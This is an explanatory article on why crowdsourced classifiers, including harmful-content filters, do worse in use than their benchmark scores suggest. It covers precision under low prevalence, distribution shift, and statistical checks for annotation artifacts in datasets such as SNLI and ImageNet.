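# Classifiers trained on crowdsourced data: why benchmark accuracy overstates performance in use, and how to test for it

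## What a benchmark score measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A spam filter separates spam from other email; an image classifier identifies the object in a photograph from a list of options; a natural language inference model classifies a pair of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Developers usually train a classifier instead of writing the sorting rule themselves. They collect examples, attach the right answer (the label) to each, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers mostly agree with the labels.

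Classifiers now do much of the screening on the internet and around AI systems. Social media companies use them to look for hate speech, and AI companies use them as guardrails, which screen the messages going into a language model or the text coming out. Researchers also train probes, small classifiers that take as input a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it processes text). All of these need labelled examples, often thousands of them. A common way to get them is crowdsourcing, in which many paid or volunteer workers, usually online, each do a small share of the work. The resulting classifier can score very well on its benchmark and still do badly on the inputs it receives in use, because the score measures something narrower than performance in use.

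### From a crowdsourced dataset to a score

Sometimes the workers write the examples. For SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that had to be true of the photo, one that might be true and one that could not be true. The instruction for each sentence determined its label. In other projects, the examples already exist and the workers only label them. The photographs in ImageNet, a dataset widely used in image recognition, came from web searches. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), at least ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace looked at each photograph, and the curators threw out labels on which the workers disagreed.

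A filter for harmful messages usually relies on labelling of this second sort. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter for Polish. More than 1,500 volunteers labelled 6,885 texts, a mixture of people's prompts to Polish language models and social media posts. Each text got seven or eight ratings on average. For testing, the team counted a text as hateful, for example, if at least 60% of its raters thought it was. About 45% of the texts were harmful or potentially unsafe, because the team had prefiltered the collection for dangerous content to keep harmless text from dominating it.

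Developers then set some of the examples aside as the held-out test split. The classifier never trains on these examples, so it cannot do well on them just by memorising answers, and its results on them become the benchmark score. In their main evaluation, Wróbel and colleagues trained on 2,295 texts and tested on the remaining 4,590, which had the same mix of labels as the full dataset.

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a benchmark score is a good estimate only if the test examples are independent of the classifier, they are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. By the law of large numbers, the average error on the test split then approaches the average error on an endless supply of examples from the same distribution. With 4,590 test examples, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of less than one percentage point.

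In practice, "the same distribution" means the process that produced the examples, including the particular websites, prefilter, instructions and workers. A random split draws the training and test examples from the same process, so the score estimates performance only on more data made the same way. Even a careful copy of that process can produce different data. When another team rebuilt the ImageNet test set following the original procedure, well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images. The team attributed the drop mostly to subtle differences in how it had collected them.

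Every correlation in the training data reappears in the test data with the same characteristics, which *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) presents as the strength of the method. This is why the estimate works, but it can also let a bad rule go unnoticed. If the harmful messages in a dataset happen to be longer than the harmless ones, a filter that relies mostly on length will score well on the test split too.

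### Accuracy, recall, precision and the false positive rate

Suppose a filter gives every message a score between 0 and 1 and flags those above some threshold. Its developers try it on 10,000 messages, half of them harmful. It catches 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful messages and wrongly flags 250 of the 5,000 harmless ones. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, list the standard measures that follow from such counts:

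- Accuracy is the share of all messages that the filter gets right, here 9,250 of 10,000, or 92.5%.
- Recall is the share of harmful messages that it flags: 4,500 of 5,000, or 90%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless messages that it flags: 250 of 5,000, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful: 4,500 of 4,750, or about 95%.

Papers often merge precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.92 here.

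Recall and the FPR are each calculated from one class, but precision is calculated from both, so it depends on how many messages each class contains. If the same filter receives 10,000 messages of which 70 are harmful, the prevalence is 0.7%. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports this as the average share of hate speech in a random day of tweets.

| | Half harmful | 0.7% harmful |
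|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages, and how many the filter flags | 5,000, flags 4,500 | 70, flags 63 |
| Harmless messages, and how many the filter flags | 5,000, flags 250 | 9,930, flags about 497 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95% |
| Precision | 95% | 11% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.20 |

The filter hasn't changed, but eight out of nine flags are now false alarms. Its accuracy has gone up, but accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare. A filter that flagged nothing would be 99.3% accurate on this traffic. Giving the same answer every time can also score well when the class being detected is very common. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) point out in *Baszta* that a program that answers "crime" to every prompt gets an F1 of 0.910, pooled over all categories, on Gadzi Język, a Polish test set in which 97% of the prompts concern crime.

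### The precision formula

Write π for the prevalence, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. Out of all messages, a share πR is harmful and flagged, and a share (1−π)F is harmless and flagged. So

precision = πR / (πR + (1−π)F).

If a classifier has a recall (R) of 0.9 and a false positive rate (F) of 0.05, its precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%, when 50% of the items are positive. When only 0.7% are positive, its precision is 0.0063 / (0.0063 + 0.04965), or about 11%.

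The formula is easier to understand as odds. Among flagged messages, the ratio of harmful to harmless is π/(1−π) times R/F. R/F depends on the filter and is 18 here, while π/(1−π) depends on the traffic. At a prevalence of 50%, flagging raises the odds that a message is harmful from 1:1 to 18:1. At 0.7%, it raises them from about 1:142 to 18:142. To get back to 95% precision at the same recall, the filter's FPR would have to drop from 5% to about 0.035%, or one false alarm per 2,800 harmless messages.

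When a class is ten times rarer, a classifier needs a false positive rate (FPR) roughly ten times lower to keep the same precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when attacks make up 1% of all interactions. When they make up 0.1%, it must wrongly interrupt only 0.1% of harmless interactions to reach a similar precision, 47.4%. Precision falls less if the FPR is low to begin with. For a text-message spam filter with a recall of 98.66% and an FPR of 0.82%, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) calculates a precision of 99.18% on balanced data and 86.36% when 5% of messages are spam. The same calculation gives about 46% when 0.7% of messages are spam.

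The mathematics is not new, but people seldom have a case where they can check it, because anyone who could identify the false alarms would already have removed them. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found such a case in finance. Their detector scanned stock-index futures for sudden price moves and recorded each as an economic announcement, and official release dates showed which of those announcements had really happened. Precision was 100% on the US Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, where every candidate was a real announcement, and 91% on first Fridays of the month, where prevalence was 82%. Someone who averaged the two would expect 95.5% elsewhere. But on a wider set of business days, where about one candidate in ten was real, measured precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% given by the formula.

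The close match supports the arithmetic more than the assumption that recall and the false positive rate stay constant. The detector's recall was 90% on the Federal Reserve's calendar but about two thirds on the other two sets of dates, and the 17.7% was calculated using the recall for the set in question. A developer who has only a benchmark has to assume that recall and the false positive rate will be the same in use, and they may not be.

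### AUC and average precision

All the measures so far depend on the threshold, which developers can change for each use. AUC and average precision summarise the scores without fixing a threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. For a small set of messages, one can compute it by going down the list from the highest score, noting the precision at each harmful message, and averaging those values.

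If a classifier gives three harmful messages scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful message scores higher in eight of the nine harmful-harmless pairs, so AUC is 0.89. When the messages are ranked from highest to lowest score, precision at the three harmful messages is 1, 1 and 3/4, for an average precision of 0.92. If each harmless message appears ten times instead of once, AUC is still 0.89, but ten harmless messages now rank above the last harmful one. Precision there drops to 3/13, and average precision falls to 0.74.

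McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give the general relation. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen harmful message, F(t) the FPR with the threshold at t, and A(t) the share of all messages that score above t. Then, with E for the average over harmful messages,

AUC = 1 − E[F(t)]

average precision = 1 − (1−π) · E[F(t) / A(t)].

Prevalence appears only in the second line. Average precision can't be interpreted without knowing the prevalence because, as Saito and Rehmsmeier note, random scoring gets an average precision equal to the prevalence. An average precision of 0.3 is therefore worse than chance on a balanced test set but far above chance when the prevalence is 0.7%.

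McDermott and colleagues show that average precision is not always a better measure than AUC for rare classes, although many papers claim it is. Correcting the order of two neighbouring messages raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises average precision more near the top. Average precision therefore suits a team whose moderators can read only the highest-scoring messages. If missing a harmful message is the more serious mistake, errors further down the list matter more, however rare the class.

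### Three kinds of distribution shift

A classifier's deployment distribution is the range of inputs it receives in use, with their real frequencies. A distribution shift is any difference between this distribution and that of the training or test data. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of shift by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y changes.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, p(x), while the right label for any given input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but pedestrians should still be labeled as pedestrians.

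Prior probability shift is a change in the class frequencies, p(y), while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. The move from 50% harmful messages to 0.7% is an example if the harmful and harmless messages are each of the same sort as before. Recall and the FPR then don't change, because each depends on only one class, so the precision formula is exact.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, p(y|x). *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. The paper calls this "label shift", a term that other authors use for a change in class frequencies.

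Prior probability shift is the easiest of these to correct, because a developer who knows the new prevalence can adjust for it by calculation. Covariate and concept shift generally require further assumptions or knowledge of the domain, as *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes for the related problem of estimating class frequencies. Deployments tend to involve all three shifts at once.

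### Four sources of the gap

A classifier may do worse in use than on its benchmark because the examples are unrepresentative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two public collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with about 9,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real ones. Some of this gap is expected because most real users ask for nothing harmful, and the paper notes that its comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. Still, a classifier trained only on such prompts has learned from a narrow range of what people type.

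The labels may also fail to match the task. Górski and colleagues built a Polish filter and ran it at the same setting on several sets of supposedly harmless text. Its false positive rate was 5.5% on text that was actually safe, but 85.5% on posts that moderators of the Polish site Wykop.pl had let stand. Those posts are full of profanity and insults, which the moderators tolerated but the filter had learned to flag. Górski and colleagues don't blame the test set for this result. Bielik Guard, another filter, had a false positive rate of 23.0% on the same posts and a better F1.

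A spurious feature predicts the label in a dataset but doesn't determine it in the real task, and a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a feature. Hupkes and colleagues cite toxicity classifiers that gave high toxicity scores to "I am a gay man" because the word "gay" often appeared in the toxic comments they were trained on. A spurious feature is called an annotation artifact when it comes from the way workers had to write or label the examples. A shortcut is a property of the classifier rather than of the data in use, and it does no visible harm until a shift breaks the correlation.

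The last source is a difference in prevalence, which can greatly reduce precision even if there are no other problems. HerBERT-PL-Guard, another Polish filter, is an example. On a test set in which 43.7% of the items were harmful, Górski and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.816 and an FPR of 7.0%, which together imply a precision of about 89%. On 3,000 random prompts from Polish users, only a few percent of them harmful, Wróbel and colleagues measured a precision of 31.55%, even though the FPR was lower, at 4.70%.

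A single low score in real use doesn't show which of the four causes is responsible, but the precision formula can account for the effect of prevalence. Suppose the filter from the worked example has a precision of 4% on real traffic, where prevalence alone would have lowered it to 11%. If its recall is unchanged, its FPR must be about 15% rather than 5%, and something other than prevalence is causing the extra false alarms. Finding that cause requires separate tests: reading the training examples and checking their labels, writing inputs on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, trying the classifier on datasets from other sources, and labelling a random sample of the inputs it receives in use.

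## Checking the training examples for patterns that give away the label

Annotation artifacts are hard to notice by reading training examples one at a time, because each example can be fine on its own. Finding them requires counting how often patterns occur across the whole dataset.

Most of the checks come from work on natural language inference. Each example there is a pair of sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis, and its label is entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral.

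### What the SNLI instructions left in the data

The premises in SNLI are mostly photo captions from the Flickr30k collection. About 2,500 workers wrote the hypotheses without seeing the photos. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) reprints the instructions given to the workers, which included examples for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field". "There are animals outdoors" was the example of a true sentence, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" of one that might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" of a false one.

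The labels were good by the usual standards. Four other workers labeled each of about 57,000 pairs, and at least three of the five labels (theirs and the writer's) agreed for 98% of the pairs.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, then trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. You usually can't tell whether "The man is sleeping" is true without the caption, so the classifier should have done little better than always guessing the most common label, which scores 34.3% on SNLI, but it scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset made in a similar way but with premises from fiction, phone calls and other genres, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, where always guessing the most common label scores about 35%.

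The workers had habits that hinted at the label. For entailed sentences they used general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", since replacing "dog" with "animal" is a quick way to write something true. For neutral sentences they added a purpose, a cause, or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". For contradictions they wrote "nobody", "no" or "never", or described someone sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a photo. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Length was another clue, as the median neutral sentence had nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have made entailed sentences just by deleting words from the caption.

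Some of these habits match the example in the instructions. "There are animals outdoors" contains two of the words most associated with entailment and leaves out the number of dogs, and "to catch a stick" is a purpose clause. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers, but they didn't test this by giving other workers a different example. Priming isn't needed to explain "sleeping", which is a fast way to write a contradiction. The classifier reached 67% by combining many small clues. Among the five words most associated with contradiction in SNLI, none appeared in more than 3.2% of the contradictions.

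Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. They tested three strong models of the time that had been trained on both sentences. The best of them scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On one of the MultiNLI test sets, it scored 77.0% overall, 87.6% on the easy examples and 64.1% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The split is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the hard examples may be harder for other reasons too, and a model that used only the same clues would get almost none of them right, while the best model got most of them right. Finding out whether a trained classifier uses a pattern requires tests on the classifier itself.

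### Partial-input baselines

The hypothesis-only classifier is a partial-input baseline. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, list the steps:

1. Choose a part of the input that should not determine the label by itself.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training examples.
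4. Measure its accuracy on the shortened test examples.

The developer then compares the result with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. A message to a hate speech filter has only one part, but the developer can still train a classifier only on properties that shouldn't determine the label, such as the message's length, its punctuation or the website it came from. If length alone gives an AUC of 0.8, something is wrong with the dataset.

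Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran this check on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). A classifier that saw only the hypotheses beat guessing by 35 percentage points on SNLI and about 20 on MultiNLI, the two datasets for which workers had written the hypotheses. In five others, workers had only judged sentence pairs that already existed or that a program had made. On the test sets, the classifier did no better than guessing for three of those five and beat it by about five and seven points for the other two.

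This suggests that labelling existing text is safer than asking people to write it, but the comparison is confounded by dataset size. All the datasets with no gain had 10,000 examples or fewer, which gave the hypothesis-only model much less to learn from than SNLI's 550,000. Data that wasn't written for the task can also give away the label just as badly. On a dataset that researchers had converted automatically from another language task, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for models given both sentences.

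A high partial-input score shows only that a classifier could do well without the rest of the input. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) found in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that a model trained on full SNLI pairs did use the premise. The score is also harder to interpret when the baseline is a powerful model. Current language models beat chance on multiple-choice tests when given only the answer options, and *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that their written reasoning often went beyond simple cues. A high score from a simple word-counting classifier is clearer evidence of artifacts.

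A dataset can still contain patterns that give away the label when a baseline that sees only one sentence of each pair scores low. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. The two words together determined the label, but neither did alone, so the baseline couldn't find the pattern. A classifier that saw both sentences could score 100% without understanding them.

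Something similar happens in the real SNLI. When Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. One of those examples was "The young boy is crying", which the model correctly labelled a contradiction once it had the word "camera". In similar training examples, children in front of a camera were smiling.

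### Pointwise mutual information

A partial-input baseline shows that there is a pattern somewhere. To find out what it is, one can count how often each word occurs with each label. Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ] = log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ].

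The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label is zero if the label is as common among examples containing the word as it is in the whole dataset, and positive if it is more common.

PMI is misleading for rare words, because a word that occurs only once has a 100% share for one label and so gets the highest possible score. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each word's count under each of the three labels. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, then counts as 103 out of 303, or 34%, which is almost exactly the share expected by chance. A word that occurs 600 times, with 93% of those in contradictions, still gets 73%. But the choice of 100 is a judgement, and PMI can't be used to tell whether a small lean is real or due to chance.

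### Why more data does not help

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) derives a proper test from a simple model of how a dataset becomes biased. Suppose workers are writing film reviews, half positive and half negative, and an unbiased process would use "amazing" equally often in both. When a worker thinks of a negative review containing "amazing", it sounds wrong to them, and with probability r they reject it and think of another.

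Out of every 200 reviews containing the word that come to mind, 100 are positive, and the worker keeps them all. The other 100 are negative, and the worker keeps 100(1−r) of them. The replacements come from the same process, so they don't change the ratio. Among the reviews that end up in the dataset,

p(positive | "amazing") = 100 / (100 + 100(1−r)) = 1 / (2−r).

If workers reject none of the reviews that sound wrong (r = 0), the share is 50%. If they reject half, it is 67%, and if they reject all, it is 100%.

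The true share is 1/(2−r) regardless of the dataset's size, and the observed share gets closer to it as the dataset grows. If r is 0.1, the true share is 52.6%. At 100 occurrences, chance moves the observed share up or down by about five points, which hides the bias. At 10,000 occurrences, chance moves it by only half a point, and the bias is plain. Collecting more examples in the same way therefore makes an artifact easier to detect, both for a statistician and for a classifier in training, rather than diluting it.

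Gardner and colleagues use the model because its outcome resembles that of many real biases, such as priming by instructions. They don't claim that people literally write the way it describes.

### The z-test

The test asks whether a word's label share is further from the expected share than chance would explain. If a word occurs n times, a share p̂ of them with the label in question, and p₀ is the share one would expect with no bias, then

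z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1−p₀)/n).

SNLI's three labels are almost equally common, so p₀ is 1/3. Under the rejection model, extended to three labels, a word would have 40% of its occurrences in contradictions if workers rejected a quarter of the entailed and neutral sentences in which it came to mind.

| | 1,000 occurrences | 10,000 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Share in contradictions | 40% | 40% |
| Standard error | 1.49 points | 0.47 points |
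| z | 4.47 | 14.14 |
| PMI (natural log, no smoothing) | 0.18 | 0.18 |

For a single word, a one-sided test at the 1% level flags any z above 2.33. But SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, so the test could flag about 280 of them by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by 28,000 and raises the threshold for z to about 4.96. The word with 10,000 occurrences is far above it. The word with 1,000 falls just short, although its z of 4.47 would be strong evidence if the developer had suspected that word beforehand. A word with a 40% share passes the threshold at about 1,230 occurrences, and at 10,000 occurrences even a 35.7% share is enough.

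This is why the test finds many more words than PMI does. The two words with the highest z for the neutral class in SNLI were "for" and "to". Neither looks like a give-away, but both are so common that even a slight association with the class is very unlikely to be due to chance.

If the classes are unequal, p₀ should be the label's share of the dataset, for example 0.45 for the harmful class in the Bielik Guard data. The test also treats every occurrence as independent, so one worker who used the same phrase 500 times can greatly inflate z. Reading well down the list can reveal patterns that the top few words miss. For example, film reviewers sometimes type their score ("8/10") into a review, which gives the label away. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) looked for this in IMDb film reviews and found one number among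 the five words with the highest PMI. When the words were ranked by z, there were numbers in the top ten but none in the top five.

Neither statistic can find a pattern that isn't on the list of features. For instance, word counts can't show that entailed hypotheses tend to reuse words from the premise. A developer can add such features by hand or, more recently, have a language model suggest them. *UNMASK* (2026) gives a model batches of training texts without their labels. The model proposes patterns in the wording, the structure or the relation between parts of the text, each with a line of code that returns true or false for any input. The developer can then compute the same statistics for each pattern as for a word.

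### Which correlations are a problem

Gardner and colleagues assume that no single word in a language task should carry any information about the label, which they admit is a strong assumption. A program that only has to sort film reviews should treat "amazing" as evidence of a positive review, and they call this correlation spurious only because they want to measure language understanding. A hate speech filter is closer to the review sorter, because slurs are more common in hate speech and a filter that ignored them would perform worse.

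Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues against the assumption using restaurant reviews of the form "the pizza was delicious". Suppose the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so 80% of the pizza reviews are positive. "Pizza" then predicts the label, but replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change whether a review is positive. A classifier that relies on "pizza" will fail where tastes differ. "Delicious" also predicts the label, but it does so because it helps make the review positive. The z-test flags both words without distinguishing between these two cases.

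It can also miss words that matter. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use a negated verb ("wasn't disappointing", "wasn't delicious"), neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" correlates with the label, even though changing either one reverses the meaning.

A combination of words can give away the label even when no single word does. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases in which "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the dataset passes a check of single words. But a classifier that has memorised the word pairs will get all four right and then call "not very good" positive, because it contains "very good".

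The test can't prove either that a dataset has a harmful artifact or that it has none, but it produces a shortlist of words to check with little effort. Eisenstein accepts that a spurious feature will show up as a correlation, and argues that telling it apart from the harmless correlations takes knowledge of the task. For each word on the shortlist, someone has to judge whether changing that word alone would change the right label, and whether the correlation is likely to hold in the deployment distribution. Unlike most slurs, the word "gay" in a set of toxic comments fails both checks.

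### Splitting the data by worker

Some patterns come from individual workers instead of the shared instructions. A few workers often write much of a dataset. One worker wrote 24% of the examples in OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A random split puts such a worker's examples in both the training and the test data, so a classifier scores higher on the test if it learns that person's habits.

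In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt into a classifier, is more accurate when given the ID of the worker who wrote each example. Adding the ID raised accuracy by 4.2 points on OpenBookQA (84 workers) and 1.6 points on MultiNLI (380 workers). The 1.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA (132 workers) could have been due to chance. BERT could also often identify the writer from the text alone, especially on CommonsenseQA.

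They then tested five groups of five less productive workers in each dataset. For each group, they held out all the examples its members had written, trained on everyone else's, and compared the accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are noisy, but accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. On the other two datasets, accuracy rose for some groups and fell for others.

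New workers might just write harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues held out the examples of one productive worker at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training data, keeping its size constant. This should barely help if the questions are just hard. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the five most productive workers. On MultiNLI it hardly changed, so the differences there were probably due to difficulty. MultiNLI is much larger than the other two datasets and depends less on a few people.

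Geva and colleagues recommend that no worker contribute to both the training and the test data, which is only possible if the dataset records who wrote each example. For a collection of social media posts, the equivalent is to put all of an account's posts in either the training data or the test data.

Splitting the data by worker doesn't reveal habits that all the workers share. Everyone who wrote for SNLI read the same sentence about animals outdoors in the instructions, so the resulting pattern appears on both sides of any split. For the same reason, as Gardner and colleagues point out, hiring more workers averages out personal quirks but not the effects of shared instructions.

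### What local edits can remove

A local edit is a small change to an existing example, after which someone relabels it. The aim is to break up a correlation between certain words and a label by pairing the same words with a different label.

Gardner and colleagues show that whether editing removes an artifact depends on how often the edits change the label. Suppose 70% of the reviews containing some word are positive. If editors keep that word, change something else and reverse the label every time, 30% of the edited reviews containing the word are positive, so it now predicts a negative label as strongly as it used to predict a positive one. If they reverse the label half of the time, the share is 50% whatever it was before. This assumes that the edits are unrelated to the words, which is never quite true when people make them, so Gardner and colleagues offer it as guidance, not a guarantee.

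The two real datasets fit the theory. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, 43% of the edits for a typical word changed the label, and almost no words in the edited questions showed a detectable bias. In the IMDb reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals. Pooling the original and edited reviews would balance the words that editors left in place, but not the ones they added or deleted to reverse the label.

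Removing a correlation between a pattern and the label doesn't guarantee a better classifier. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained models on SNLI examples and versions of them edited by crowdworkers. These models did no better on other data than models trained on a similar amount of unedited SNLI data, and were sometimes less robust on challenge examples.

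Language models can now make such edits cheaply, but the edits can introduce new problems. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) used model-written edits to build a test set in which phrases like "nobody is", which almost always signal contradiction in SNLI, occurred equally often with entailment and contradiction. But only one example in six was neutral in the combined set of originals and edits, so a classifier that never answered "neutral" would be right more often than before the edits were added.

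### What filtering can remove

The alternative is to delete examples that contain give-aways. Gururangan and colleagues warn that this can create new artifacts. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word only in entailed and neutral sentences, so it becomes a sign that the answer isn't contradiction. Filtering also removes legitimate knowledge from the data, such as the fact that a dog is an animal.

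Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, avoided the first problem by recalculating z after each batch of examples they added. Each time, they updated the list of the most biased features and rejected new examples that contained them. The features included word pairs, sentence length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. They used a language model to write replacements for the rejected examples. Training BERT on the resulting dataset instead of on SNLI raised its accuracy on the hard SNLI examples from 80.3% to 82.8%, but lowered it on the ordinary test set from 90.5% to 88.1%.

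Another option is to keep every example but change how much each one counts in training. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) weights each example by roughly 1/p(label | hypothesis), so an example counts for less if its hypothesis gives the label away. In one setting, this lowered the accuracy of a model trained on MultiNLI from 76.2% to 66.7% on MultiNLI's own test data, but raised it from 41.2% to 48.6% on JOCI, a dataset in which MultiNLI's artifacts point to the wrong label. Accuracy on the original dataset doesn't always fall. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a related method that reduces the weight of such examples improved accuracy on SNLI itself by 0.2 points.

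Part of the original benchmark score came from the artifacts, so a lower score after filtering is no reason to reject the filtered data. Only a test on other data can show whether the classifier has got better or worse.

A filter removes only the patterns that its features or its model can detect. The wrong answers in SWAG, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, were selected to be hard for existing models to rule out. The first models to try it scored 59%, and BERT soon reached 86%. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue against filtering harder, because after single words are balanced across the labels, pairs of words can still give the label away, and after pairs are balanced, triples can. If every combination were balanced, the dataset would have nothing left to learn from.

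Preventing artifacts is easier than removing them. Gardner and colleagues suggest showing workers a picture instead of a text, or giving them random words to include. Gururangan and colleagues suggest running a baseline during collection to flag sentences that rely on an overused trick.

### Examples written by language models

Many developers now use language models to write training examples, and some crowdworkers do so without being asked. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers on one summarisation task had probably used a model.

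Proebsting and Poliak gave the SNLI instructions, almost unchanged, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training captions. A BERT classifier that received only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the models' datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written one. A simpler classifier that used only ten words as features got more than 60% right on each of the models' datasets, but barely beat guessing on SNLI.

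The models' sentences showed the same patterns as the workers', but more strongly. GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by placing people in a pool. "Swimming" occurred more than 16,000 times in its roughly 134,000 hypotheses, and 92% of those uses were in contradictions. In Mistral's data, "There", the first word of the instructions' example of a true sentence, occurred almost 17,000 times, 99% of them in entailments. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the human-written data scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences and 72% on other human-written ones.

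Checking whether the labels were correct would not have exposed these patterns. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of the labels in a sample of GPT-4's pairs, slightly more than for SNLI.

The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage. About 2,500 people wrote SNLI, while a single model wrote each of these datasets. The workers were also advised not to reuse sentences, whereas the models wrote each set of three without access to the earlier ones. Proebsting and Poliak used 2023 models with a single prompt and didn't filter the results. Better prompts and newer models may well produce more variety.

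Using several models may add less variety than one would hope. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) had a range of models write wrong answers for multiple-choice questions, and found that the models' answers resembled one another but generally not those written by people. It did not test whether a classifier could exploit this. But if a developer takes harmless prompts from real users and has a model write the harmful ones, a filter could learn to recognise the model's style instead of the harm. A partial-input baseline on length and punctuation, and a z-test on the words, would give some warning before the developer trains the filter.

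## Checking the labels and who gave them

A dataset with no give-away patterns can still have wrong labels. Some are mistakes that more careful workers would have avoided. Others arise because the labelling procedure has workers answer a slightly different question from the one the classifier will face. These are harder to notice because careful workers agree on them.

### How ImageNet's labels drifted from the task

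An ImageNet model has to decide which of 1,000 classes a photograph belongs to, but the workers who checked the photographs considered only one class at a time. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes the process. Each photograph's initial label was the class the curators had searched for when they found it. Workers then saw a grid of search results for one class, such as "whippet", and selected the photographs that contained one, ignoring any other objects. They didn't know what the other classes were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, so a worker checking one breed could easily accept photographs of another.

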